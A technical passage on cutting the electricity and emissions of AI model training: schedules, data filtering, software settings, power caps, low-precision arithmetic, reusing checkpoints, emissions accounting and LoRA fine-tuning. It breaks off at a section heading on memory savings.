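With the usual cosine schedule, developers who want to compare a model after different amounts of training need a separate run for each length. The schedule raises the learning rate briefly, then lowers it along a smooth curve that reaches its minimum at a planned final step. Much of the improvement comes as the rate gets low, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is worse than the result of a shorter run that completed its own curve. Comparing checkpoints from a single run is therefore misleading.

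A warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids this by holding the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it only at the end. The developer saves a checkpoint before each planned endpoint, then trains a copy briefly with a falling learning rate to produce a finished model. The main run continues at the constant rate.

Suppose a developer wants versions of the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example trained on 0.5, 1 and 2 trillion tokens, and the decay takes the last 10% of each length. The constant phase has to reach 1.8 trillion tokens, and the three decays add 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 trillion.

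| Plan | Tokens processed | Computation | H100-hours | Emissions at 400 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate cosine runs | 3.5 trillion | 1.47 × 10^23 FLOP | 103,000 | 45 t |
| One shared run with three decays | 2.15 trillion | 0.90 × 10^23 FLOP | 63,000 | 28 t |

The shared run saves 39%. With decays of 20%, it would save 34%. A developer who needs only the longest model saves nothing, because both schedules then process 2 trillion tokens.

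The comparison assumes that both schedules produce equally good models. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) found this to be roughly true in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, mostly with models below a billion parameters. The schedule also works at a much larger scale. The developers of Apertus used it to train their 70-billion-parameter model.

For a single run whose length is fixed in advance, another schedule may be better. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) compared several schedules in *Straight to Zero* and got the best results by lowering the learning rate in a straight line to zero. A model with 610 million parameters trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the common schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak rate. That is 60% less computation, and changing the schedule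 requires no extra computation itself. A saving this large may not carry over to models a hundred times the size.

In a similar case, according to Dainelli and colleagues, another group revised the training procedure for the weather model Pangu and reached a stable result 30% faster without further tuning.

Developers can shorten some runs through early stopping, which means regularly testing the model on data held back from training and ending the run once the score stops improving. This suits small models trained for many epochs, or passes through the same data. *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between the number of epochs and performance, which suggests that many developers train for more epochs than they need. Developers train large language models on most of their data only once or a few times, and the loss usually keeps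 falling slowly until the end, so they have to decide when further improvement is no longer worth the energy.

### Training on less data

Computation is proportional to the number of training tokens, so a developer who can remove a fifth of them without lowering quality saves a fifth of the energy. Duplicates are the easiest to remove. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) removed repeated passages and near-identical documents from training datasets. This made the datasets up to 19% smaller, and models with 1.5 billion parameters predicted text as well as before. The search for duplicates ran on ordinary processors and used less energy than it saved. However, a developer who has already decided to train on 2 trillion tokens will replace the duplicates with other text, which improves the model but doesn't change emissions.

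Developers can also save computation by choosing training text for its quality. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a small classifier to select web pages. Their 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Llama 3 8B across 53 tests and took 6.6 times less computation to train. The two models differ in more than their data, so the whole saving can't be credited to text selection.

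Selecting training data also uses energy. Lakim and colleagues used 2.35 MWh to clean and filter the text for Noor, equal to 6% of the energy used in the main training, so filtering would have to shorten training by at least 6% to save as much energy as it used. That energy could be spread across other projects, because the same pass filtered text in 48 languages.

Deciding which data to use can take much more computation than filtering it. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues report 2.42 million GPU-hours of experiments on mid-training and data mixing, nearly twice the 1.28 million hours of the final pre-training runs. Testing data on smaller models could reduce this. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on 25 datasets. The results from the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a billion-parameter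 model about 80% of the time. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried gave better decisions for the same computation. A wrong choice matters little when two datasets are nearly equal in quality, so an 80% success rate may be good enough for early rounds.

In weather and climate research, developers can also use fewer input variables. Dainelli and colleagues cite a cloud-cover model that performed as well with 4 to 10 variables as with all 24, and a forecasting study in which training on part of the data worked as well as, and sometimes better than, training on all of it. They recommend using only as much detail as the question requires. For example, monthly averages are enough to study changes over seasons or decades. The checklist includes no energy measurements for these cases, and a team that has to train dozens of models to find the right variables could use as much energy as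 it saves.

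## How can the same training run use less electricity?

The model, the data and the number of training steps determine nearly all the useful arithmetic in a training run, but the electricity used can still vary several-fold. Chips use much of it to move numbers to and from memory, and they keep drawing power while they wait for data or for each other.

### Software settings on one server

The main evidence comes from López-Rauhut and colleagues, who used a wattmeter to measure the electricity used to train a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. They trained it on a single Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU from 2020. They used PyTorch, the most popular training software, and changed its settings one at a time.

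| Setting | What the chip stops doing | Gain in images per joule | Electricity saved per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | Moving and multiplying 32-bit numbers where 16 bits are enough | 188% | 65% |
| TensorFloat-32 | Multiplying at full 32-bit precision | 63% | 39% |
| Compilation | Writing intermediate results to memory between operations | about 8% | about 7% |
| Mixed precision, compilation and FlashAttention-2 | All of the above, and leaving some of its circuits idle during attention | over 300% | over 75% |

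Mixed precision does most multiplications on 16-bit numbers and keeps 32 bits where rounding errors would build up. This halves much of the memory traffic and lets the chip use its fast 16-bit circuits. TensorFloat-32 is a milder version that shortens numbers only inside the multiplication circuits, so it doesn't reduce memory traffic.

Without compilation, PyTorch runs each operation as a separate small program that reads its input from memory and writes its result back. Compilation merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results stay on the chip. One compilation mode that only shortened the pauses between programs saved no electricity, so the 8% saving probably came from merging operations.

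Attention is the part of a transformer that compares every token, or every patch of an image, with every other. The simplest method writes the whole table of comparisons to main memory. Memory-efficient versions work through the table in small blocks on the chip without storing all of it. PyTorch's default was already memory-efficient, so the experiment measured only the gain from switching to FlashAttention-2, a faster version that divides the work better among the chip's circuits. If the gains multiply, that switch contributed a factor of about 1.3 to the fourfold total.

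The fourfold gain applies only to a developer who starts with all three settings off. One who already uses mixed precision would gain a factor of about 1.4. The results also come from one workload on one server, and they measure images processed per joule, not the energy needed to reach a given accuracy.

That limit matters most for batch size. A larger batch keeps more of the chip busy and uses each read of the parameters for more images. Mixed precision freed enough memory to double the batch, which raised the gain from using mixed precision from 188% to 195%. But a larger batch also means fewer parameter updates per pass through the data, so the model may need more passes. *Zeus* (You, Chung and Chowdhury, 2022) measured the GPU energy used to train six models to a fixed accuracy on a V100. Choosing the best batch size cut that energy by 3% to 65% compared with the usual choice, and the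 best size was not always the largest.

Slow data loading wastes electricity because the GPU has to wait for images. When López-Rauhut and colleagues moved their images from a solid-state drive to a mechanical hard disk, images per joule fell by 65%, so each image took almost three times as much electricity. The hard disk could read 239 MB per second in sequence but only 0.7 MB per second when the data was in small, scattered pieces. Packing the images into long files, reading these in order and shuffling the images in memory almost eliminated the difference between the two drives. Developers can therefore use a hard disk, which has less than a tenth of the embodied emissions of a solid-state drive.

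### Software updates and idle servers

With all available optimisations on, images per joule roughly doubled between PyTorch 1.7, from late 2020, and version 2.2, although version 2.0 was 25% less efficient than the one before it. Version 1.12 switched off TensorFloat-32 by default to improve numerical accuracy, so a developer who relied on the defaults would have used about 85% more electricity per image after updating to it. It is worth measuring the electricity use of a short run after each update.

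López-Rauhut and colleagues then estimated the emissions of a server that processed the same number of images every day from 2021 to 2026. They included embodied emissions and compared good practice with two bad habits. The two ends of each range below are for servers that start out busy 30% and 90% of the time, not necessarily in that order.

| Increase in total emissions | Poland | Germany | Sweden |
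|---|---|---|---|
| Never updating PyTorch | 30–40% | 23–35% | 3–7% |
| Leaving the server on when idle | 18–85% | 16–64% | 3–7% |

Skipping the updates raised electricity use by nearly half in all three countries. The effect on total emissions was small in Sweden because electricity there is so clean that making the hardware caused most of the footprint. The busier a server is, the more updates matter relative to switching it off. The server drew 80 W when idle, or about 700 kWh over a full year, compared with 0.2 W when off.

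### Power capping

A power cap limits how many watts a chip may draw. When the chip reaches the limit, it lowers its clock speed and voltage. The power used for calculation rises roughly with the cube of clock speed, so running 10% slower cuts that power by about 27% and the energy per calculation by about 19%. However, the rest of the machine must run for longer, so a very low cap wastes energy.

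López-Rauhut and colleagues found that the best power cap raised images per joule by only 4% to 5% on the two newest cards they tested. They contrast this with *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), which reported a gain of up to 45% on an H100. That study trained a larger vision transformer and capped the chip at 400 W instead of its usual 700 W.

Some of the difference probably comes from the hardware, since the two workstation cards have power limits of only 250 and 300 W. Some comes from how power was measured. The H100 study measured GPU power and added an assumed 25 W per chip for the rest of the server, while López-Rauhut's team metered everything. The earlier worked example allowed 300 W for the rest of the server. The table applies both allowances and assumes the chip runs at its power limit.

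| H100 training a vision transformer | 700 W | 400 W | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 306 | 259 | −15% |
| Joules per image, with 25 W for the rest of the server | 2.37 | 1.64 | −31% |
| Joules per image, with 300 W for the rest of the server | 3.27 | 2.70 | −17% |

The more realistic allowance almost halves the saving, but the capped run still takes 18% longer, so a 30-day job would take more than 35 days. The same cap added 22% to the time needed to pre-train a language model with 8 billion parameters. A longer run also accounts for a larger share of the hardware's embodied emissions, so a cap could increase total emissions if the electricity is very clean.

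The best cap also depends on the chip and the task. For language-model pre-training, it was 400 W on the H100 and 500 W on the H200, which has faster memory. A cap has no effect on a chip that already draws less than the limit. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that this is common when language models generate text. In a similar inference test, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that lowering the cap from 400 to 300 W cut speed to a third and raised energy per token by a factor of 2.5.

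Zeus, the system that You and colleagues built, finds the cap automatically. It tries each permitted limit for a short stretch of the first pass through the data, then uses the one with the lowest cost:

cost = η × energy + (1 − η) × maximum power × time

The developer sets η between 0, which counts only time, and 1, which counts only energy. Zeus also finds the best batch size, but only over repeated runs, so it suits models that a company retrains regularly rather than a single large pre-training run. On the six V100 workloads, the best power cap alone saved 3% to 32% of GPU energy, and the best combination of cap and batch size saved 24% to 75%.

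Operators can also cap power across a whole cluster. According to *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025), researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory added power monitoring and capping to Slurm, a program that assigns jobs to machines. This let them lower peak demand and schedule more work for cooler periods.

### Waiting in large clusters

A large training run splits the model across many chips, which exchange results at every step. *Kareus* (Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, 2026) measured the energy used by 16 A100s training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each chip reached 99 trillion FLOP per second, a utilisation of 32%. About 20% of the chips' energy was static, meaning they would have used it over the same time without calculating anything. The other 80% was dynamic, meaning it depended on the work done and the clock speed.

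Raising utilisation from this level cuts training time more than it cuts electricity use. When the researchers overlapped communication with calculation, each step took 5% less time but only 1% less GPU energy, because the chips still did the same work. The saving for the whole data centre would be larger, since the other equipment also runs for less time.

Slowing down chips that would otherwise finish early saves more electricity. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. Developers can rarely divide the layers into equal amounts of work, so some groups finish early and then wait. *Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training* (Chung, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents Perseus, a system that lowers the clock speed of these groups so that they finish just in time.

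Perseus saved 3% to 13% of GPU energy on A100s and 16% to 29% on A40s, and no run slowed by more than 2.3%. Very large models are easier to divide evenly, which leaves less to save. For models of about 175 billion parameters on A100s, the estimated savings were 13% to 15% for GPT-3 and 4% to 10% for BLOOM. The estimates rose to as much as 30% when overheating or a power limit slowed one copy of the model, because all the other copies could then slow down too.

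Wu and colleagues' system, Kareus, controls both the clock speed and the timing of communication. On 16 A100 GPUs, it used 7% to 22% less GPU energy than Megatron-LM, a standard training program, and was up to 15% faster. Perseus saved 7% to 12% in the same tests. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,280 to 10,240 chips, the researchers estimated savings of about 20% for Kareus and 14% for Perseus.

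These percentages cover only the GPUs. If we include the rest of the computing equipment, using Morrison and colleagues' factor of 1.74, and assume that this equipment draws constant power, Perseus's 14% saving becomes about 8% of the total. Kareus's 20% becomes about 15%, because it also shortens each step by 9% and the other equipment therefore runs for less time. The figures for thousands of chips are extrapolated from small tests, and the same University of Michigan group developed Zeus, Perseus and Kareus, so a trial by another team on a large cluster would be useful.

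Failures also waste energy. One broken chip can stop the whole run, which then has to resume from its last checkpoint. Suppose 4,096 chips draw 560 W each, as in the Apertus run, and save a checkpoint every two hours. A failure would waste an hour of work on average, or 2.3 MWh, plus whatever the chips use during the restart. Saving every half hour would cut the loss to about 0.6 MWh, though writing checkpoints can also hold up the chips. Few developers publish how much they lose to failures. The overheads in the Apertus plan added nearly half to its GPU-hours, so better reliability could save more than any of the schedulers above.

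### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Mixed precision normally means 16-bit numbers, but newer chips can also multiply 8-bit and 4-bit ones. A 4-bit number in Nvidia's format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains how Nvidia makes such coarse numbers usable. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scale is 0.02, so 0.12 is stored as 6. A value of 0.046 in the same block becomes 2.3, which rounds to 2 and counts as 0.04.

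The chip rounds the corrections to the parameters up or down at random, so that 2.3 becomes 2 in 70% of cases and 3 in the other 30%. The errors then cancel out on average, whereas always rounding to the nearest value could push the corrections steadily in one direction.

On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the peak speed of 8-bit multiplication is twice that of 16-bit, and the peak speed of 4-bit is four to six times that of 16-bit. Whole training runs speed up much less, because attention, parameter updates and some layers stay in higher precision, and converting the numbers takes time. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that 8-bit training took 7% to 22% less time. On consumer GPUs, *LLMQ* (2025) reports that it was about 50% faster for sufficiently large models. With 4-bit numbers, *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speed-up of about 20% over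 16-bit, or 17% less time, which is the same as if only 22% of the run had become four times as fast.

These savings are in time, and the electricity savings may be smaller. In inference tests, *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) found that moving from 32 bits to lower precision made large models process prompts up to 10 times faster but cut GPU energy use by at most a factor of 4, because the faster circuits drew more power.

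Nvidia used 4-bit training to pre-train *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture of experts with 550 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit methods on two smaller models. The table shows how much higher the loss was with 4-bit training than with more bits.

| Model | Training tokens | Compared with | Increase in loss |
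|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 8-bit | just over 1.5% at the end |
| 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% at the end |
| 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% at the end |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.4% on average |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others because Nvidia did not train a full 16-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra. It switched copies of the partly trained model to 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and compared only those stretches of training, so the result may understate the gap.

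The 1% gap in loss had little effect on most test scores. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for the version trained in 8 bits, but its average on coding tests was lower, at 56.7% compared with 59.5%. Closing the gap with extra training could use up much of the electricity saving, because loss falls slowly late in a long run. Nvidia suggests switching to 16 bits for the last part of the run instead.

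The larger risk is that a run fails late. Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4-bit numbers, but it trained successfully when the last 15% of layers stayed at 16 bits. They also found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short test can favour the wrong one. Restarting a 1-trillion-token run that failed at 300 billion would waste 30% of the planned computation, more than the 17% of time that 4-bit training saved for Dory.

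## How much does reusing an existing model save?

Starting from an existing checkpoint can cut the electricity for a training run by a factor of thousands, compared with several-fold for better software and chip settings. The saving is this large because most of what a language model has to learn is the same for every use. A model for legal questions and one for medical notes both need grammar, common facts and the ability to follow an argument. A checkpoint's parameters already encode much of this, so further training only has to adjust them.

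Reusing a model can save computation even when the model is from early in pre-training. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) tested checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open model, on a reasoning task that requires looking further ahead at each stage. A checkpoint from step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through pre-training, completed an early stage with about an eighth of the computation that a randomly initialized model needed. The checkpoint from step 100,000 completed a later stage with about a ninth of the computation that the step-1,000 checkpoint needed.

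For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example, fine-tuning all the parameters on 100 million tokens compares with pre-training as follows.

| | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 trillion | 100 million |
| Computation | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| H100-hours | 59,000 | 3 |
| Energy | 65 MWh | 3.2 kWh |
| Emissions at 400 g/kWh | 26 t | 1.3 kg |

The ratio is 20,000, the same as the ratio of the token counts, assuming both jobs reach 40% utilisation. Small jobs often do worse. If the smaller job reached only 10% at the same power draw, the ratio would fall to 5,000. If the developer also needed 20 attempts to find good settings, it would fall to 250.

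The bigger assumption is that the developer would otherwise have pre-trained a model from scratch, which few would have done. Most would have written a better prompt for an existing model or downloaded one that someone else had already fine-tuned. For them, fine-tuning adds 1.3 kg of emissions instead of saving 26 tonnes.

### Continued pre-training

Some changes, such as teaching a model a new language or updating its knowledge, need far more than 100 million tokens. For these, developers can use continued pre-training, in which they raise the learning rate again and train the finished model on billions of tokens of new text.

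In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) compared continuing to train an existing model with starting over. They took a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens and trained it on 300 billion more from a newer dataset. It performed about as well as a model trained from scratch on both datasets, and the update took half the computation. The advantage grows with repeated updates. A developer who starts with one dataset and adds three more of equal size, one at a time, processes four datasets' worth of text by continuing but ten (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) by restarting each time.

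The main risk is forgetting, because training on new text changes parameters that older abilities depend on. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new data. Ibrahim and colleagues used 5% replay for the new English dataset and 25% when they taught German to a smaller English model. Replay requires access to the original data, which many developers don't release.

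### Turning a small model into a larger one

Upcycling converts a dense model into a mixture of experts. In each layer, the developer makes several copies of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. These copies are the experts, and an added router sends each token to a few of them. The new model starts with the old one's abilities, but its experts start out identical and are slow to specialise.

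Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, addressed this by setting a randomly chosen half of each expert to new random values. They converted a dense model with 3.7 billion parameters into a mixture with 18 billion, of which 5.9 billion are active, and trained the mixture on 500 billion tokens. The scores are averages over 12 tests in Japanese and English.

| Model | Computation (10^22 FLOP) | Average score |
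|---|---|---|
| Original 3.7B dense model | 2.70 | 38.7 |
| The same dense model, trained for longer | 5.58 | 41.1 |
| Mixture of experts from scratch | 1.98 | 40.1 |
| Upcycled mixture of experts | 1.98, or 4.68 with the original model | 44.4 |
| 13B dense model | 7.43 | 44.5 |

Nakamura and colleagues report that upcycling matched the 13-billion-parameter model with about a quarter of the computation. That figure leaves out the computation used to train the original dense model, and including it raises the share to 63%. Some of the remaining saving comes from the mixture-of-experts architecture rather than from reuse. A fairer test of reuse would give the mixture trained from scratch the full 4.68 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train it on about 1.2 trillion tokens.

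Longer training runs can erase the advantage of starting from an existing model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that the Olmo developers don't upcycle because of an earlier experiment, in which they converted a 1-billion-parameter model by plain copying and compared it with a mixture trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead after about 600 billion, which is early in a run of several trillion. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that a developer with no existing checkpoint does better to train the mixture directly than to train a dense model first and convert it.

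Some developers upcycle for long runs anyway. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-0.6B into a 17-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 0.86 billion active parameters, then trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens. In a 100-billion-token test, the upcycled model improved faster than one started from random weights, but they don't report how much computation upcycling saved over the full run. By the FLOP formula, the full run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the original Qwen3-0.6B had already taken about five times as much, if it used the 36 trillion tokens reported for its model family.

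Upcycling also needs plenty of general training text. *SPRI* (2026) found that without it, all the earlier upcycling methods tested did worse than fine-tuning the dense model.

Model growth widens a model or adds layers but keeps it dense. *μpscaling small models* (2026) widened a small GPT-2 model and trained it until it matched the best loss of a wide model trained from scratch. This took 5.8 times less computation than training from scratch, or 2.2 times less when the small model's own training is included. For an image classifier, the savings were only 2.0-fold and 1.3-fold, respectively.

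The advantage of growing a smaller model into a larger one can also disappear with longer training. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) doubled a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters by stacking copies of its layers. The grown model was better after short training, but a model trained from scratch eventually overtook it.

### Merging and shrinking models

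Merging combines several fine-tuned models by averaging their parameters. It works when all of them started from the same checkpoint, because fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. The averaging uses almost no energy, but testing different combinations uses some.

In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model 72 times with different settings. The best single version classified 80.4% of test images correctly, and a model made by averaging the weights of selected versions classified 81.0% correctly. A developer who has already searched for good settings gets this improvement with almost no extra computation, but fine-tuning 72 models just to average them would waste energy.

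Merging models with different skills loses more quality. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) merged eight image classifiers, each fine-tuned for a different task. The merged model averaged 86.0% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for the separate models and 93.5% for one model trained on all eight tasks. Merging therefore suits developers who can accept that loss or who lack the data for joint training.

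Pruning with distillation shrinks an existing model instead of growing it. The developer measures how much each layer and neuron contributes to the output, removes the least useful, and trains what is left to imitate the original model's predictions. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at Nvidia used this method to make 8- and 4-billion-parameter models from one with 15 billion. Each needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model trained from scratch. They also scored up to 16% higher on a broad knowledge test, though the smaller one was still about six points below the original.

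Token counts overstate the computation saved, because the 15-billion-parameter model must also process every token to produce the predictions that the smaller models are trained to match. This adds two operations per token for each of its parameters, which reduces the saving for the two small models together from 40-fold to about 22-fold. For all three models, the saving is about 1.7-fold, because training the largest takes most of the computation. A developer who wants only a 4-billion-parameter model and has no larger one to prune should train it directly.

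### When the base model has trained for too long

More pre-training usually makes a model a better starting point, but it can also make the model harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before fine-tuning. Stopping at 2.3 trillion would have saved 23% of the pre-training computation.

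They found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In the smaller model, the decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. If the threshold rises in proportion to size, which they did not test, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the problem could soon matter for popular small models.

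Later checkpoints are also saved when the learning rate is lower, which complicates the comparison. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in experiments on models of 15 to 90 million parameters and still found that longer pre-training caused more forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the effect to the falling rate itself, which makes small changes to the model's parameters more damaging.

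Liew and Kato found a related effect in more than 450 runs of continued pre-training and model growth:

loss ≈ A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the base model, and D₂ is the number used afterwards. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the results. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, but it also moves the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each additional second-stage token lowers it less. The same formula fitted best with 25% replay and with checkpoints saved before the learning rate fell, so neither precaution removes the effect.

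The formula predicts that a less-trained base would eventually outperform a more heavily trained one. Liew and Kato tested this with a very small model and about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the results were too noisy to confirm or refute it. The prediction is therefore a reason to expect smaller savings from a heavily trained base, but not to avoid using one.

Developers can reduce forgetting by changing either fine-tuning or pre-training. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage from overtraining when fine-tuning includes replay or shifts gradually from the old training objective to the new one. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) steers pre-training towards parameters that tolerate small changes. Models trained this way forgot 80% less when fine-tuned to the same loss on computer code. However, the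 standard form of this technique calculates the corrections twice at every step, so using it throughout pre-training would nearly double the computation.

### When reuse adds emissions

Fine-tuning a large existing model can save energy in training but use more overall, because a large model needs more computation for every token it processes. Suppose a company that wants to sort customer emails could either fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model above or train a 300-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, about four times as much as fine-tuning the large one. But the small model needs 13.4 billion fewer operations per token, so its total computation is lower after about 1 billion tokens, or 2 million emails of 500 tokens each. This assumes that both models do the job equally well and use the same energy per operation. Small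 models often leave chips partly idle, which would delay the break-even point.

Cheap fine-tuning also encourages people to do more of it. At 1.3 kg each, 20,000 runs would release as much as pre-training the model once. Wang and colleagues estimate an average of 8 tonnes for popular fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, compared with 12 tonnes for foundation and other standalone models, which suggests that many of these jobs must be far larger than the one in the example.

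Their 4,000-tonne total for fine-tuned models leaves out most of the site's 2 million repositories, although many of these hold copies or converted versions that involved no new training. If fine-tuning had released 1.3 kg for each of a million uncounted models, they would add 1,300 tonnes. At 13 kg each, they would add 13,000 tonnes, over three times the total for the popular models.

### Who should count the original emissions?

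Whether reuse looks efficient depends heavily on how much of the base model's training the later user has to count. Wang and colleagues say that how to divide emissions among the parties involved is an open problem. This table shows the two extremes for examples from this section.

| Form of reuse | Comparison | Saving if the base model is free | Saving if its training counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|
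| Fine-tuning a 7B model | Pre-training it | 20,000-fold | None |
| Widening GPT-2 | Training the wide model from scratch | 5.8-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Drop-Upcycling | 13B dense model | 3.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Pruning a 15B model to 8B and 4B | Training both small models from scratch | 22-fold | None (30% more computation) |

Someone deciding whether to use an existing checkpoint can exclude the emissions from training it, since they have already happened. But a developer deciding whether to train a new base model should compare the total emissions from training and adapting it with those of the alternative. Excluding the base model's emissions also ignores the possibility that demand for reusable models leads developers to train more of them.

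Dividing the original emissions among all users avoids both extremes. If 1,000 developers fine-tuned the model in the example, each would take on 26 kg of its 26 tonnes, 20 times what their own run released. If 20,000 did, each share would be 1.3 kg. But when the first developer reports, nobody knows how many others will eventually use the model, so earlier figures would have to be revised repeatedly. Equal shares would also assign a hobbyist as much as a company that serves millions of people. Shares based on the number of tokens processed would be fairer, but companies rarely publish token counts.

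The simplest solution is for the original developer to report all the pre-training emissions once, and for later users to name the base model and report only the emissions they add. Anyone can then total the emissions without double counting, or divide them differently for another purpose.

### What open release makes possible

All of these methods require access to a model's weights (its parameters). If a company offers its model only through a website or programming interface, customers may be able to fine-tune it on the company's servers, but they can't merge, grow or prune it themselves.

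Intermediate checkpoints let researchers study training without repeating it. Springer and colleagues could compare checkpoints of OLMo-1B only because its developers had published them. Repeating that 3-trillion-token run would have taken about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP by the FLOP formula and, under the assumptions of the worked example, released between 5 and 6 tonnes.

Existing checkpoints can also help developers decide whether a new run is worthwhile. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) used an existing checkpoint to predict which test problems a new round of post-training (the stages after pre-training) would help a model solve. The predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual gains for one base model and 0.28 for another, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best predictor that used only the base model. These correlations are weak, so the predictions can help rank possible experiments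 but can't replace them.

Training logs are useful for the same reason. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) credits 22 of its findings to re-examining saved checkpoints and logs, without new training. Nakamura and colleagues released their data, code, checkpoints and logs from more than 200,000 H100-hours of experiments. At 1 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.1, repeating those experiments would use about 220 MWh, more than three times the energy needed to pre-train the 7-billion-parameter model in the example.

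## Does parameter-efficient fine-tuning save energy or only memory?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small share of a model's parameters, or a few added ones, and freezes the rest. This greatly reduces the memory that training needs, but its effect on energy is much less predictable. The measurements below range from a saving of more than half to an increase.

### How LoRA works

The most popular method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices (tables of numbers) that multiply the data passing through each layer. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

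W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training changes B. At rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, which is 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

For GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000, but it cut the memory needed by only a factor of 3 and computation by even less.

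### Why computation falls by a third at most

For each token, full fine-tuning does three things with every matrix, and each takes 2 FLOP per parameter:

1. It multiplies the incoming numbers by W to get the layer's output.
2. It multiplies the error coming back from the layer above by W, to pass the error down to the layer below.
3. It combines the error with the incoming numbers to work out how to correct W.

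LoRA skips only the third step. The model still has to make predictions, and the error still has to be passed down to the small matrices in the lower layers, so LoRA uses 4 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives this derivation and also counts the computation for A and B, which for the matrix above is under 1% of the total for full fine-tuning. In the earlier example of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, energy would fall from 3.2 to about 2.2 kWh.

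LoRA reduces computation in training overall, although *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) states that it adds computation. The small matrices do add some, but LoRA saves far more by not computing gradients for the frozen weights.

LoRA isn't always faster. The multiplications by A and B are too small to keep a GPU busy, and the chip does them one after another. In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) timed three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on an A100 and found that the steps above took 11% to 47% longer with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning at the same batch size. If the chips drew the same power, LoRA used about 18% more energy per token.

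### How much memory does it save?

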